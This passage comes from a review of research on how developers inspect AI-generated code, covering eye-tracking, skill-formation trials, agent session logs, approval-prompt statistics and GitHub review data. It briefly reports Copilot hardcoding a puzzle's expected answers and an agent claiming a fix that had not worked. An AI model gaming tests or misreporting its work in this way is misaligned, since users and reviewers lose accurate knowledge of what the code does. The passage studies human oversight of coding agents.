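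The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organizations in two European countries, with seven years' experience on average. They reviewed each file as a pull request for up to ten minutes, then approved it, commented on it or requested changes. They had no tests to run, because the researchers wanted to know how people checked the code by reading it.

People looked at labeled code for longer. The label's estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% credible interval of 0.09 to 0.56. If those figures translate directly into looking time, the label added about 39%, and plausibly anything from 9% to 75%. The increase varied by passage. People spent up to 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex passage of 25 lines, and about five seconds (a third) longer on six lines with nested conditions. The label made hardly any difference on five simple lines that converted a temperature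 in the same style as the functions above them.

These times are short. If the extra 15 seconds was a 60% increase, people looked at the unlabeled version of the 25-line passage for about 25 seconds, or one second per line, and at the labeled version for about 40 seconds.

The label did not make people scan the code more finely. Average saccades were between 85 and 110 pixels long with or without it, and on most passages they differed by two or three pixels, far less than the width of a word. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labeled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

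#### What the reviewers said they did

Khojah and colleagues interviewed all the participants afterwards, and people's accounts often did not match their eye movements. Many said they had reviewed labeled code more thoroughly, although their saccades were no shorter. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed their approach or criteria, but even they tended to pay some extra attention to the labeled passages. One of them, a software engineer with eight years' experience, described this as "a glance to see if it is doing something absolutely stupid", and otherwise relied on the tests.

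The other 12 said they looked for different things in labeled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked for readability and consistency with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A test manager in the first group, with six years' experience, claimed to pay little attention to AI code unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the labeled passages than on the others. So asking a team how carefully it reviews AI code will probably reveal little.

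The label also changed how people interpreted strange code. In the puzzle program that Tang and colleagues used, Copilot had partly faked the solution by writing the example's answers straight into the code. One participant saw the numbers 1, 2 and 3 there and assumed they had some special meaning. Similarly, a game developer in the newer experiment would think there was "probably a reason behind it" if a person had written something oddly complex, but would see it as a warning sign in an AI's code.

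Fourteen people said they used the prompt in the label. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Others read it first, as documentation, and then read the code. Both uses are sensible, but checking code against a prompt won't reveal a mistake in the prompt itself. If the user in the bird-strike example had asked for totals that count blanks as zero, the code would have matched the prompt.

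#### Doubts about the thoroughness result

One reason for caution is the design of the label. The labeled passages had a heading, a highlight and a prompt, while the unlabeled ones had none of these. People may look at a highlighted block whatever its heading says, and comparing code with a prompt takes time. Repeating the experiment with a highlighted heading that named a human author would show how much of the extra time was due to the mention of AI.

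The word "thorough" is also ambiguous. Saccade length measures how far the eyes jump, and a person who reads a passage twice with the same care has the same average saccade length as a person who reads it once, but has been more thorough in the ordinary sense. The participants who said they had been more thorough may have been right, and may have spent the extra time on a second reading.

Counting the faults people found would be the best way to tell whether the extra 15 seconds helped, but Khojah and colleagues did not do this. They had planted several faults in each file, such as a wrong variable, that left the program valid but made it do the wrong thing. They wanted to give people something realistic to notice, and told them that they would not assess their performance. Participants also knew that a tracker was following their eyes, and a researcher sat in the same room, facing away to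 be less intrusive. This may well have made them more careful than usual with every file, which would make the label's effect harder to see.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

A much larger experiment did score the decisions. On sites such as GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a few lines of a proposed change, and someone can reply with a specific revision that others accept or reject with one click. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a set of changes that included one of these revisions. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. The researchers also controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could identify both over-compliance, which is accepting an incorrect revision, and under-compliance, which is rejecting a correct one.

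People accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on how much complexity mattered.

This appears to conflict with Tang's result, in which knowing that a model wrote the code helped people fix it. One possible reason is that the tasks were so different. Tang's participants had an hour in total to search for faults, so knowing the code's origin could change where they looked. That is less likely when the task is a single click on a revision. Also, the comments in Tang's programs were the model's instructions, so people who knew about the model learned something true about what the code was meant to do, whereas a bare "AI" or "human" label gives a reviewer nothing to check the code against. Alternatively, Tang's result may have been partly luck, since each group had 14 people.

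Attitudes toward AI-written code may also have changed. Tang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which reviewers were less likely to accept pull requests they believed came from a machine. By 2026, most programmers had used AI tools themselves, and an "AI" label on code may no longer put them off.

The eye-tracking results fit better with this experiment than they first seem to. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, the label added the most time when the code was complex, and Singh and colleagues found more mistaken acceptances of complex code. A reviewer who distrusts complicated AI code may look at it for longer, still be unable to work out what is wrong with it, and approve it. No experiment has tested this on the same people, but it would explain how a label can change how long people look at code without changing what they decide.

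Complexity is a particular problem for generated code because agents can easily produce large changes. A project could limit the size and complexity of the changes it accepts, which on this evidence would help reviewers more than a label. Khojah and colleagues also recommend limits on size. They recommend clearer company policies too, because their participants' policies called for extra care with AI code without explaining what that involved.

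Reviewers' attention is easier to steer by pointing to a particular place. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automated review to start from. The developers concentrated on the places the model had flagged, and did not find more high-severity problems than they did without its help. Time spent on flagged code may leave reviewers less time for the rest.

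### Whether users understand what they accept

All these experiments assume that the reviewer can follow the code. Bainbridge worried that plant operators' knowledge would fade without use. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the related possibility that people who learn something new with an AI's help understand less of it afterwards.

The participants were 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. Half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without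 AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and which sells the coding agent Claude Code, describes the participants as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been programming for seven years or more.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, a gap of 17 points, while its chart shows about 50% and 65%. People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

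The questions covered three skills. Debugging questions asked people to find and explain errors, code-reading questions asked what a piece of code does, and conceptual questions were about the ideas behind the library. The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin explain this by what people practiced. Both groups had read code during the tasks, but the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. For inspection this is the worse way round, because a reviewer who can follow what the code does but is poor at seeing where it would fail is likely to approve the path function. (Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by skill in advance, so it is less certain than the overall result.)

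Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
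| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The first and fourth rows are the most relevant to inspection. In both, the assistant wrote the code and the person put it into the program. People in the fourth row then asked questions until they understood the code, and took about four and a half minutes longer. They scored more than twice as high as people in the first row, and higher than the average for people who had written everything themselves.

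But there were only two of them. People also chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable, and Anthropic says the analysis does not establish cause. The third row is still a useful warning. These people kept asking the assistant to check the code, which can feel like diligence, but they were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz.

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it measures what people picked up in half an hour, not whether experienced programmers lose skills over years. It also covered a library that none of the participants had used before. Programmers may understand an assistant's code well when it is of a familiar kind. The result for unfamiliar code is worrying, because people often turn to an assistant when they don't know how to do something themselves.

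*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered quiz questions about code with and without an AI assistant. Their average scores were nearly identical, at 3.22 with the assistant and 3.23 without. Scores were high in both conditions, so the code may have been too easy for an assistant to make a difference. During the task, people also had to respond to a small signal, which is a standard way to measure mental load because people react more slowly when they have less attention to spare. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with the assistant, but they did not rate the work as any harder, which is another case of people misjudging how they were working.

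### Reviewing because someone asked

Participants in these experiments reviewed code because a researcher had asked them to. Tang's participants knew that their job was to check and repair it. Khojah's had to make a decision on each file and could not approve one without opening it. When an agent reports that a task is finished, a developer can merge the change without looking at it. Experiments of this kind cannot show how often that happens, because participants do not have that option.

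The experimenters also removed many of the ordinary reasons for skipping a review. Participants had time set aside, nothing else to do, and about 77 lines to read at a time, in a file that did not depend on any others. The code also had plenty of faults, whereas faults may be rare in real work, which is when Bainbridge expected attention to fail. But the code was not theirs, and nobody had to maintain it or answer for it if it broke. That would probably make people less careful, so the bias runs in both directions.

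*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) criticizes earlier studies on similar grounds, because they often use small changes from systems the reviewers don't know, with no real purpose and no author to talk to. Its researchers instead observed ten experienced reviewers and asked them to think aloud. That is more realistic, but one of the ten said being watched may have made the review more thorough than usual. Jarmak adds that experiments can also make reviewers look worse than they are, because an interface may hide the evidence they need. Khojah's participants, for instance, could not run tests, which some said they would normally depend on.

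The trial by Shen and Tamkin comes closest to showing what people do unprompted. Participants were told to finish as fast as they could and were not asked to review the assistant's code, though they knew that a quiz was coming. Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 16 had the assistant write code for them, and four of those never asked it for anything else. Only five had it both write code and explain it. Others may have read the code without asking about it, which a chat log would not show.

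## Recordings and logs of everyday use

Programming tools keep records of ordinary work, in which nobody asks the programmer to judge a file. A coding assistant can log every suggestion it shows and what the programmer did with it. A coding agent keeps a transcript of the user's requests, the files it edited and the commands it ran. A project's history holds its commits, the sets of changes that somebody deliberately saved. Researchers can combine these records to work out which of a model's lines a person accepted, edited or deleted, and when the person stopped an agent partway through a task.

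Reading is missing from that list because logs don't record it. Suppose two programmers each receive the flawed path function from Perry's experiment. One studies its four lines for two minutes, decides they are fine and accepts them. The other goes to make coffee, returns after two minutes and accepts them without reading them. Both logs show an acceptance after two minutes, even though only one programmer read the code.

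Edits are better evidence of inspection, since it is hard to change a line without looking at it, but a programmer can fix one line and ignore the twenty below it. People delete code because they read it and found a fault, because the program crashed, or because they no longer want the feature. They also interrupt agents for various reasons. A screen recording supplies some of the missing information, but someone has to watch it and judge what the person was doing.

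### Programmers who labeled their own recordings

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had the programmers do that job themselves. They recruited 21 people through a large company's developer mailing lists and gave each one a task of up to 20 minutes, such as finding correlations in a table of data or writing tests for a function. The participants used the August 2022 version of Copilot.

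Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their own screen. Software had split it into short segments, with a break wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the participant accepted or rejected one. The participant gave each segment one of about a dozen labels, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, or thinking about and verifying a suggestion. On average, each participant labeled about 150 segments. An observer can't tell whether a motionless programmer is checking a suggestion or thinking about something else, so asking the person minutes later is probably as good a method as any. But it misses some checking, because the rules counted a whole segment as typing if the participant examined a suggestion and then began to type.

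Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study of Copilot spent 22.4% of their time verifying its suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Time spent verifying varied a lot between people, but all except one spent at least a tenth of the session on it. Verifying and editing suggestions together took about a third of participants' time.

#### Accepting first and checking later

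One of the labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to check it later. Participants used it 61 times, for roughly one in six of the about 350 suggestions they accepted.

There were sensible reasons for doing this. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain gray text, and programmers are used to reading code in several colors that mark its different parts, which the editor added only after they accepted. Copilot also sometimes offered a program one line at a time. In one example from the paper, it suggests a line that uses a function called `cost`, which does not exist yet. The programmer can't judge the line until Copilot has written `cost` as well, and that function in turn uses another one that is still missing. (The length of the suggestion seems not to matter, as the ones people put off checking were about as long as the others.)

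When participants accepted a suggestion without verifying it first, they verified it immediately afterwards in 53% of cases. In the other cases they did something else next, and may have checked the code later, relied on running it, or forgotten about it. The probability that participants edited a suggestion was 0.53 if they had accepted it without verifying it first, and 0.18 if they had verified it first.

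Because people sometimes check a suggestion only after accepting it, the time between its appearance and its acceptance in the logs is a misleading measure of how long they spend checking. For suggestions that people put off checking, this time averaged 3.3 seconds, but the average rose to 15.2 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checking. Even when people had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they looked at it again afterwards in 19% of cases.

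The acceptance rate has the same problem. Participants accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions, but they accepted some only to get a better look. Mozannar and colleagues suggest counting the suggestions still in the code after about ten minutes. That would exclude the ones people accepted, read and deleted, but it would still include the ones they never read.

The 22.4% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers chose the tasks, which took 12 minutes on average, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before. Suggestions of only a few lines also make some checking almost unavoidable.

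### Maintainers at work on their own projects

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that the projects needed anyway, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to use AI, developers could choose any tool, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

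Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The developers also recorded their screens, and METR hired people with programming experience to label the recordings to within about ten seconds. They labeled 143 hours of video, of which 84 were good enough to use. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, often after reading, testing or modifying the code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and starting again by hand.

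In a survey at the end, 75% of the developers said that they typically read every line of AI code they used, rather than skimming it or only checking that its results were correct. This is possible if the changes were of modest size. The usable recordings lasted a little over an hour on average, so 9% of the time is about six minutes, including the cleaning. Khojah's reviewers looked at a complex passage for between one and two seconds per line, and at that pace six minutes is enough for a few hundred lines. It is unclear whether anyone reads a large project's code well at that speed, though these developers knew their projects far better than Khojah's participants knew their files.

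The 9% may be too low because of how the labeling instructions divide activities. They have a category for reading the model's suggestions, but they put looking at diffs under general version control. If a developer let the AI edit several files and then read the whole change as a diff, as is common, that review could have been labeled as version control. The instructions also count reading existing code separately, though people often have to do that to judge new code.

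Other features of the trial probably made people more careful than usual. They knew that METR might watch the videos, they earned $150 an hour, and they worked on projects with high standards, where another developer usually reviewed each pull request. METR labeled the shorter recordings first, so the longest tasks, where an AI might produce the most code, are underrepresented.

The difference between the 9% and Mozannar's 22.4% doesn't show that people halved their checking in three years. In the older study the programmers labeled their own thoughts, while METR's labelers saw only what was on the screen. Mozannar's participants also wrote small programs from scratch with suggestions arriving constantly, whereas much of the work on a large project is finding out where a change should go.

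#### The later experiment

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

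METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The pay was also lower, at $50 an hour. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early 2025 and isn't good evidence that checking a model's code now takes more time than the model saves.

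The update gives no new figures for reviewing, but it describes a change in how people work. Some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was busy, and some ran several agents at once. Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of divided attention with complacency. Working this way also makes a recording harder to label, since the screen may show one task while an agent finishes another.

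### Almost 18,000 agent sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the largest public record of people working with agents. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, with 229,000 user requests. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The developers had installed a tool by the company Entire that saves the transcript of each session next to the code. The tool also takes snapshots of the files as the agent works, so when the developer commits a change, it can tell which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. The figures here are from the second version of the dataset, from September 2026, which has more than three times as many sessions as the first, from April.

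Baumann and colleagues sort the sessions by who wrote the committed lines. In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all of them and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The last row of the table covers sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines.

| Who wrote the committed lines | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
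|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost alone | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The share of sessions in the last row has grown from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Some of that growth may come from new participants, because the number of projects rose from 205 to 707 between the two versions, and the mix of agents changed too.

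#### Agent-written and unread

Baumann and colleagues call the sessions in the last row "vibe coding", but they classify sessions by who wrote the code. A developer might ask an agent for the bird-strike program, read it, and see that it treats blank costs as zero. If the developer types the correction, the developer and the agent have both written some of the code. If the developer instead tells the agent to leave out the blanks, the agent writes that line too, and the session counts as vibe coding, even though the developer inspected the code just as well. As people get used to correcting code by asking for changes, more and more sessions will count as vibe coding, whether or not people still read the code.

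The transcripts suggest that many users in these sessions were paying attention to the code, the plan or the running program. The researchers had a language model sort users into types. The most common type, even in the almost fully agent-written sessions, was the "expert nitpicker" (36.7%), who has a fixed goal and keeps asking for precise corrections. The percentage is approximate because the model agreed with the researchers' own labels on 69 of 100 test sessions. A person can hardly ask for a precise technical correction without having looked at the code, the plan or the running program, but we can't tell from the label which of these they looked at.

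The category probably still contains plenty of unread code, since people who never read the code have no reason to edit it by hand and will almost always end up there. The 41% is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of these sessions in which a person committed code they had not looked at, and even that assumes that anyone who edits one line reads the rest.

#### What users threw away

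Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Users left out about 30%, and the agents replaced some of the others themselves. The researchers measured this by replaying each agent's edits in order, tagging every line with its origin, and comparing the result with what the developer committed. They did this only for the 47.7% of sessions that they could match unambiguously to commits.

Some of the missing 40% is surely bad code that people read and rejected. But agents also write drafts and temporary scripts, which a user can leave out of a commit without reading them. The researchers checked a sample of 100 deletions to see whether people had just moved the code elsewhere, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form.

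Users kept more of the agent's code when it did nearly all the writing (65.0% against 55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have understood the task better in those cases, or the user may have been less critical. The change over time is similarly ambiguous. In the April version of the data, only 44.3% of agents' lines reached a commit. Between April and September, agents improved and the participants changed, but people may also have become less strict.

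The figure probably overstates how well the agents perform, because a user who gives up on a session and commits nothing usually leaves no log in the dataset.

#### What users objected to

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). In another 45.7%, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often regardless of who had written the code.

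So many objections show that these users did not simply accept whatever they got, but it is harder to say how many of the objections came from reading code. In one of the researchers' examples of pushback, a user sends a screenshot to show that a feature is still broken after the agent has reported fixing it. In an example of an interruption, a user asks for a change to a project's introductory text file and stops the agent on seeing it install software. Neither user needed to read any code to object.

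The pushback rate was also especially high, at 74%, for work on the visible parts of websites and apps, where a person can see that a button is in the wrong place. It isn't obvious why the rate would peak there if pushback came mostly from reading code. The rate was equally high for a group of requests about version control, but most of those came from Entire's own project. The researchers also count a change of mind as pushback, such as when a user says "actually, let's do X instead" after seeing a perfectly good result. A small language model classified the requests, and it agreed with the researchers on whether a request was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

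#### The vulnerability comparison

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a scanner similar to CodeQL, on the project before and after each commit and counted the new warnings in the files that the commit changed. Commits from sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code introduced 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines. That is roughly 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate for code that people and agents wrote together.

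This appears to support the case for inspection. Agents also contributed to the code in the middle row of the table, but its rate was hardly higher than that of human code. Perhaps people who work on the code themselves notice the flaws in the agent's part.

The gap between the three groups is hard to interpret, though, because a third of all the warnings came from a single rule about GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. The rule applies when a job uses a component from another project and refers to it by a label that the component's owner can later move to different code. An attacker who takes over the component could then run their own code inside the job. The risk is real, but it comes from one line in a settings file rather than a flaw in the program's logic. Agents may also just set up more of these jobs. The next most common warning, at 13%, was for JavaScript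 code that builds a file path without checking its parts, which is closely related to the `/safedir` problem. The breakdown covers all the sessions together, so it is unclear how large the gap would be without the GitHub rule.

The line counts are odd too. The overall rate was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for people working alone. If that figure pools all the lines, the almost fully agent-written commits contained no more than about 6% of them, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The other commits must then have been far larger on average. People don't type that much more than agents do, so some of those lines may have been imported libraries, data or files generated by another program. Such lines seldom trigger a warning, so they would lower the rate for "human" code even if nobody had been careful.

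The groups also differ in what people were building, and a new web application gives Semgrep more to find than a change to a mature library. Semgrep can find only patterns that someone has written a rule for, so it would miss most flaws that break a policy nobody has stated. The difference between the groups is probably real, since it fits what the benchmarks show about agents, but the factor of 3.8 does not measure what people lose by not reading the code.

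#### Who keeps such logs

The dataset covers 589 users, all of whom chose to install Entire's tool and publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own project. The tool is meant to help developers keep track of what agents did to their code, so it may attract people who care about that more than most. Users also knew that strangers could read their transcripts. But people who adopt a new tool for agents within months of its release are probably keener on agents than the average programmer, and may trust them more. The dataset doesn't include company code, which other people depend on and which often has stricter rules.

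### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic can examine far more sessions than any outside researcher. By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval of every command and file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's habits changed as they gained experience, using accounts opened after September 19, 2025.

According to Blockchain News's account of the analysis, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, versus over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

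Some of experienced users' interruptions probably replace the refusals that new users make at approval prompts. Someone who approves each step can object at every prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can object only by stopping the agent. On this view, experienced users have changed their method of oversight. They let the agent work, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong, which may well be a better use of attention than approving dozens of harmless commands.

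The same figures can also be read as a sign of weaker oversight, since the share of sessions on automatic approval rose by more than 20 percentage points and the share of interrupted turns by four. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users do not intervene much more often. A person has to be watching to interrupt at the right moment, and Bainbridge objected that people are bad at watching a process that rarely goes wrong. The log records that a user pressed the stop key, but not how many harmful commands ran unnoticed while the user was in another window.

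The comparison is also partly between different people. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the publication of the analysis in February, a user had to start about five a day. People who do that have presumably found that the agent works well for them, and may have trusted it from the start. The agent asked for permission by default, so some of the rise must also come from people who took a while to find the setting or change it.

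Both figures concern action approval, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people inspect code. The prompts covered file changes as well as commands, so when people turned them off, the tool no longer stopped to show them each change. They could still read the whole diff at the end, which is often easier to understand than a series of fragments, but the logs do not record whether they did.

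#### What people approve and what they turn down

Later figures suggest that people lost little by turning the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to let certain commands through, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

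Anthropic's engineers call the underlying problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That is a likely explanation, but a 97% approval rate doesn't prove it. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing the prompts with an automated check when it published the figure. (The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed also reported approving actions more casually than they review code.)

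Claude Code can write out what it intends to do and ask for approval before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for permission. In the Stanford data, presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. So people do reject what agents propose, and they are most likely to do so when they can read a description in ordinary language of what will happen.

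Reading the agent's plan is sensible, because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before the agent has written any code, but it doesn't replace inspecting the code. A plan for Perry's directory task might say that the function will refuse any path outside `/safedir`. Every reader would approve that plan, yet it could lead to either the flawed version or a correct one.

Logs of this kind are also about to become less informative. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now decides which actions go ahead. A session without approval prompts used to mean that the user had chosen to stop looking at them, but now it usually means only that the user kept the default setting.

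## Code review records and the growth in volume

On a shared project, a colleague may still catch a fault in code that the person running the agent never read. GitHub keeps a record of every pull request, including who opened it, who commented, who approved it and when somebody merged it. Researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of these records, and companies hold similar ones for their own code, but the records show only what a reviewer typed or clicked.

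### Agent-written pull requests on GitHub

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. They used AIDev, a public dataset that labels which pull requests came from coding agents. Some labels were wrong, so they checked suspicious accounts and descriptions by hand and dropped 1,044 pull requests mislabeled as human work.

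The dataset has 33,596 agent-written pull requests in these projects. For 20,621 of them (61%), there is no recorded review by anyone, human or AI. AI reviewers alone commented on another 7,625. Only people reviewed 1,316, and people and AI reviewers both took part in 4,034, so a person visibly reviewed 5,350 of the 33,596, or 16%. (The paper's text once gives the mixed reviews as 40% of all reviewed pull requests, but its own counts make it 31%.)

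When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, the difference in human review nearly disappeared. A reader who saw only the figures above might conclude that five out of six agent-written changes go into popular software without human review.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
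| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure comes mostly from the other projects, for which the researchers had no human-written pull requests to compare. Subtracting the shared projects leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, and people visibly reviewed only about 10% of those. The reason isn't clear from the counts. Some of these projects may have a single maintainer, who runs the agent and has nobody to ask for a review. The researchers also didn't limit the count to merged pull requests, so some of the unreviewed ones may be proposals that nobody took up.

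Within the shared projects, agent-written and human-written pull requests differed in who reviewed them. Of the pull requests with any recorded review, people alone reviewed 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. People took part about equally often in both groups, but when an agent had written the code, an AI reviewer usually took part too. This could mean that people relied on the AI reviewer's comments, or just that developers who use agents to write code also tend to turn on AI reviewers.

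#### When nobody comments

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell a careful silent approval from a careless one. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent for the bird-strike program, reads its dozen lines in an editor, agrees that blank costs should count as zero, and merges the change without commenting. That pull request is counted in the 61% even though the maintainer inspected the code. The share that nobody looked at is therefore at most 61%, and probably well below that.

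The comments that do exist also need careful interpretation. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments using text rules, which agreed with their own labels on 772 of 800 test comments. In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the code and finding the error, or after seeing a failed automatic check and passing it on. The remaining category, which the researchers call human review, made up 66% of people's comments on agent-written code and 94% on human-written code. It includes detailed criticism, but also "thanks", reminders to run the tests, and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate these from real criticism but gave up because the people labeling the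 comments kept disagreeing.

### Whether projects became more careful

Duma and colleagues give one total for the whole period, which could hide a change in habits. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed projects month by month in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Most of their paper builds a theory from what programmers write online, and this data analysis motivated it. They sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests in 2025, found 2,860 still online, and collected their histories up to February 2026, which included more than two and a half million pull requests.

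In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written pull requests merged every one of them without human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to 13%. Part of the fall may have happened because projects used agents more, even if nobody became more careful. A project that merges twenty agent-written changes in a month leaves this group if someone reviews any of them, while a project that merges only one leaves it only if someone reviews that one.

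The share of individual changes merged without human review doesn't have this problem, and it fell too. Early in the period, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written ones. In the typical project it was close to zero throughout for both kinds of code, so the unreviewed changes came from a minority of projects.

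Among projects that merged any changes without review, the rate of unreviewed merges for agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, it stayed between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems. That is sensible for refactoring but less so for tests, because if an agent has put the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests, it may be easiest to spot in the tests.

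Agents' changes were also merged faster. The median agent-written pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human-written ones rose from about five hours to eight. These times are a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading, because waiting usually accounts for most of the time a pull request is open. A developer who has just run an agent is often at the keyboard when the change arrives, whereas a colleague's change may sit in a queue overnight.

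#### Who counts as a second pair of eyes

Agarwal and colleagues found that the direction of their results depends on whether people who open a pull request for an agent's work are counted as authors or reviewers. This table shows who took part in the review, averaged over projects and over the whole period.

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
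| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of agents' changes, compared with 48% of human ones (the sum of the last three rows). If the agent counts only as a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agents' changes drops to 25.4%.

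Both views are partly right. The person who ran the agent did not write the code, so they have to read it as a stranger would. But they did write the request, and they will tend to overlook any mistake in it. If they asked for blanks to count as zero, someone else has to ask whether the airports that left those blanks meant zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with reviewers approving more and commenting less as they got used to agents' code. Both findings could be true if, for example, a project started requiring approval for every agent-written change, which would raise the share with a review, while its reviewers worked faster and commented less.

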